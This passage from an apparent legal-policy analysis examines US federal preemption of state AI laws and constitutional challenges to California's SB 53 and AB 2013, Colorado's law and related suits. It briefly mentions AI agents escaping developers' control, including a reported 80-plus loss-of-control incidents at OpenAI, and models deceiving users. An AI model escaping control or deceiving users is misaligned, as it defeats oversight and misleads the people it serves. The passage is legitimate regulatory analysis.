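The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours but would still displace much of the state legislation. Trahan's planned revision would preempt only less strict state laws and would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. In a year and a half, the main proposal in Congress has gone from stopping states altogether to setting a minimum they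 can exceed, though President Trump still wants to stop them.

### One national rule or fifty

The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a state that restricts training restricts it for the whole country. Texans use the same models as Californians but have no say in California's SB 53. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, also warned against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

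Opponents reply that Congress has promised AI rules for years without passing any. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft turned the current floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". If a new danger appeared during the three-year freeze, states could not respond by regulating development, even if Congress did nothing. Representative Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

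The patchwork argument is weak against the frontier safety laws as they stand. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states. SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. The June draft would have displaced these laws while leaving hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes mostly to the states, although state laws differ much more on those subjects. That choice has some logic, because a company can change a product for one state but cannot train a separate model for each state.

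The argument for preemption would become stronger if states imposed incompatible safety requirements, or if one of them banned training above a certain size. A federal minimum would not prevent either, and the strictest large state would set the standard for everyone. People who trust California's legislature more than Congress will see this as an advantage.

A federal law could also end lawsuits by injured people, depending on its wording. Congress barred states from adding "requirements" for certain medical devices, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that this blocked many negligence suits by patients, because a jury's verdict also imposes a requirement. The June draft preserved state laws of general application, so it would probably have protected cases such as the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI.

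### Compelled speech and California's AB 2013

A state law that Congress does not preempt must still satisfy the Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws for decades. Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers is a separate question.

AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any generative AI system available to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as the sources of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and when the company collected it. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

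The result depends heavily on how closely judges examine the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three possible levels of review, and which one judges apply could also affect the frontier safety laws.

| Level of review | What the state must show | Likely effect on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis, the most lenient | A reasonable link between the disclosure and a legitimate goal | All three would probably survive |
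| Intermediate, used for most commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary | Most duties would probably survive, but the states would need evidence for each |
| Strict | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | Published safety plans and risk assessments would be in serious danger |

California wants the most lenient test, and xAI wants the strictest, arguing that the state is targeting the company's viewpoint through its data. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in central California chose the middle one in March 2026. He reasoned that the law regulates commercial speech because customers can use the summaries to compare products. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He found nothing in the statute aimed at a model's political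 views.

Bernal refused to block the law, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win after more evidence, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The company might show that the summaries tell customers little, or that California could have achieved its aim with a narrower law. Because the outcome depends so much on the evidence, companies have a reason to sue over each new disclosure rule.

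Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label because a developer does not have to reveal source code or model weights. Their group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed a brief supporting California. They note that outside researchers found child sexual abuse images in a widely used training dataset only because they could examine it. That is a good reason to want access to datasets, though a high-level summary would probably not have exposed the images.

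xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other states. At a hearing on November 18, the judges seemed skeptical of the company's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. There was no reported decision by December 5.

### What the climate ruling means for safety plans

Nine days before that hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The ruling is the best guide so far to how SB 53 would fare, because it distinguishes between kinds of disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the decision.

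One law requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny to the requirement that a company report its own emissions and those from the energy it buys, and let it stand. They applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because a company would be speaking about other people's conduct, and found that part probably unconstitutional.

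The second law requires companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The judges thought this forced companies to make subjective predictions about a politically contested subject, so they applied strict scrutiny, which the law probably failed.

AB 2013 looks more like the first law, because a summary of training data describes something the company has already done. SB 53 contains both kinds of disclosure. An incident report should be fairly safe, because it states what happened on a developer's own systems and goes to the state in confidence. The published framework is more open to challenge, because a developer has to explain when a model's abilities would become dangerous and how it would handle a catastrophe that has never occurred, and the likelihood of such a catastrophe is politically disputed. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments have the same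 problem.

California would have two good replies. First, the framework mostly describes the company's own procedures, which are facts, and the developer sets its own thresholds. Second, preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than informing investors. But even a compelling interest is not enough if the state has a less restrictive option. In the climate case, the judges suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead.

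An AI developer could likewise argue that California should require safe testing instead of making companies write about risk. If judges agreed, moving away from SB 1047's safety requirements would have made SB 53 easier to challenge in court, even though it helped the bill pass.

The published frameworks that New York's RAISE Act requires have the same weakness. The act's ownership statement should be easier to defend because it is a plain fact about the company. Illinois's audits mainly require a company to let an outsider inspect its work, which is closer to regulating conduct than speech. The climate ruling does not bind federal judges in either state, because New York is in the Second Circuit and Illinois is in the Seventh. The ruling is also preliminary, and California will have another chance to defend its climate laws at trial.

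### The Justice Department in Colorado

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, over its law against algorithmic discrimination. Besides free speech, the company raised interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, a step the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows when the attorney general certifies that an equal protection case is of general public importance.

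The Justice Department made two claims against Colorado's law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). It argued that companies could be liable for unequal results based on statistics alone, so they would have to adjust their models by race or sex, which in hiring would mean discriminating against someone else. It also argued that the law permitted intentional discrimination by exempting AI used to increase diversity.

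No judge has ruled on either claim. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that Colorado would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI did not have to make that request until the state had finished writing its rules, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). The governor signed a weaker replacement law on May 14, 35 days after xAI sued.

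A state working group had already recommended a rewrite, so the lawsuit was not the only reason Colorado replaced its law. But a company with federal support stopped enforcement in 18 days without winning an argument in court. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires companies to notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was still pending in October and enforcement was still suspended.

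The replacement removes most of what the Justice Department objected to. The department's equal protection theory would be little use against SB 53, which does not ask developers to treat any group differently. The department has also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), so its opposition is not limited to discrimination laws. To challenge a frontier safety law, it would need a different theory, most likely compelled speech or interstate commerce.

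### Trade secrets, vague terms and interstate commerce

The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a trade secret can count as property. xAI argues that publishing its data summaries would destroy its secrets. A similar argument succeeded in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity, because the state could then publish the lists. AB 2013 is safer because it requires only a high-level summary, and SB 53 is safer still because developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish.

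A law can also be too vague to enforce if people cannot tell what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset". Bernal answered that xAI used the word easily in its own complaint and that the law's list of twelve topics made the duty clear enough. Colorado's original law was more vulnerable because it required "reasonable care" against a broadly defined kind of discrimination. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with numbers, but a company could fairly ask how much deception by a model shows "materially increased" risk.

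The interstate commerce objection rests on a rule that judges infer from Congress's power over trade between states. A state may not favor its own businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. xAI argued that Colorado's law applied even if a system affected only one resident, and that the company might have to retrain its model for the whole country.

In 2023 the Supreme Court heard a similar complaint from pork producers. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the argument that a state law is invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike and requires little of them beyond staff time. A state law that forbade a company to train a model in another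 state would be much harder to defend.

### What agencies can do without Congress

Courts also limit what federal agencies can do. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used this doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

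These limits make it hard for the administration to use the FTC or the FCC to preempt state laws. The FTC proposed its policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. It reasoned that customers expect accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers a model toward some other goal, even to obey a state law. A state law that required such deception might be preempted.

Under the statement, a company can also easily comply with both laws by clearly telling users how it has adjusted the model. It then deceives no one, so the laws do not conflict. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, concludes that the commission barely argues for preemption. The theory also covers only what a model tells its users, which SB 53 does not require developers to change.

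The same limits would restrict a president who wanted stricter safety rules. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency could not require approval for AI models without a new act of Congress. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for the technology.

Even with a statute, developers could argue that blocking a release is a prior restraint, where the government stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which researchers use to communicate ideas, but not model weights, which are closer to instructions for a machine. They expect an approval system to survive if it has enough procedural safeguards, so the time limits and quick hearings in the FRONTIER Act would help in court.

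Classifying AI research as secret, as the United States did with nuclear research, would be much harder. The government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which would be difficult for most papers given current disagreements about when AI might become catastrophic.

### Rulings to come and how to write a safer law

The Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013 will probably come first. A narrow ruling for California would protect summaries of training data but leave safety plans uncertain. A ruling that applied strict scrutiny would endanger almost every AI disclosure law in the court's nine states. Only the Supreme Court could settle the matter nationally, through either the xAI case or the climate case.

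No court has yet considered a direct challenge to SB 53's published frameworks. If the attorney general sued a developer for breaking its framework, the developer would have a strong incentive to bring one. The attorney general might therefore prefer to sue first over a false statement or an unreported incident, where the First Amendment defense is weaker.

Legislators can draft laws to reduce these risks. A rule that companies must isolate their test environments regulates conduct, so it avoids most of the compelled speech problem. Required disclosures should cover facts about a company's own systems, such as how many times it lost control of an agent. Companies could send their predictions about future risk to a regulator in confidence, but watchdogs such as the Midas Project could not then check them.

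States also need evidence of the harm a law is meant to prevent. In the climate case, California claimed to be preventing misleading advertising, but the judges rejected this because the state had not shown that companies routinely misled people. California could now cite the more than 80 times OpenAI reported losing control of its agents, evidence that legislators did not have when they passed SB 53. Legislators should also specify that the rest of a law survives if a court strikes down one part. The judge in the climate case still has to decide whether the emissions law can stand without its section on suppliers and customers. If it can't, California will probably lose the whole law.

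A bill in Congress that creates a safety agency should state the agency's powers explicitly, including any power to block a model. Trahan's plan to preempt only weaker state laws needs a precise test for which laws are weaker, because a state law can be stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Suppose a state required reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone, while the federal law allowed 72 hours and covered every loss of control. If judges compared the laws as a whole, they might strike down the state's shorter deadline. If they compared each duty separately, a developer would have to meet the 24-hour deadline when someone was hurt and the 72-hour deadline for any other loss of control.
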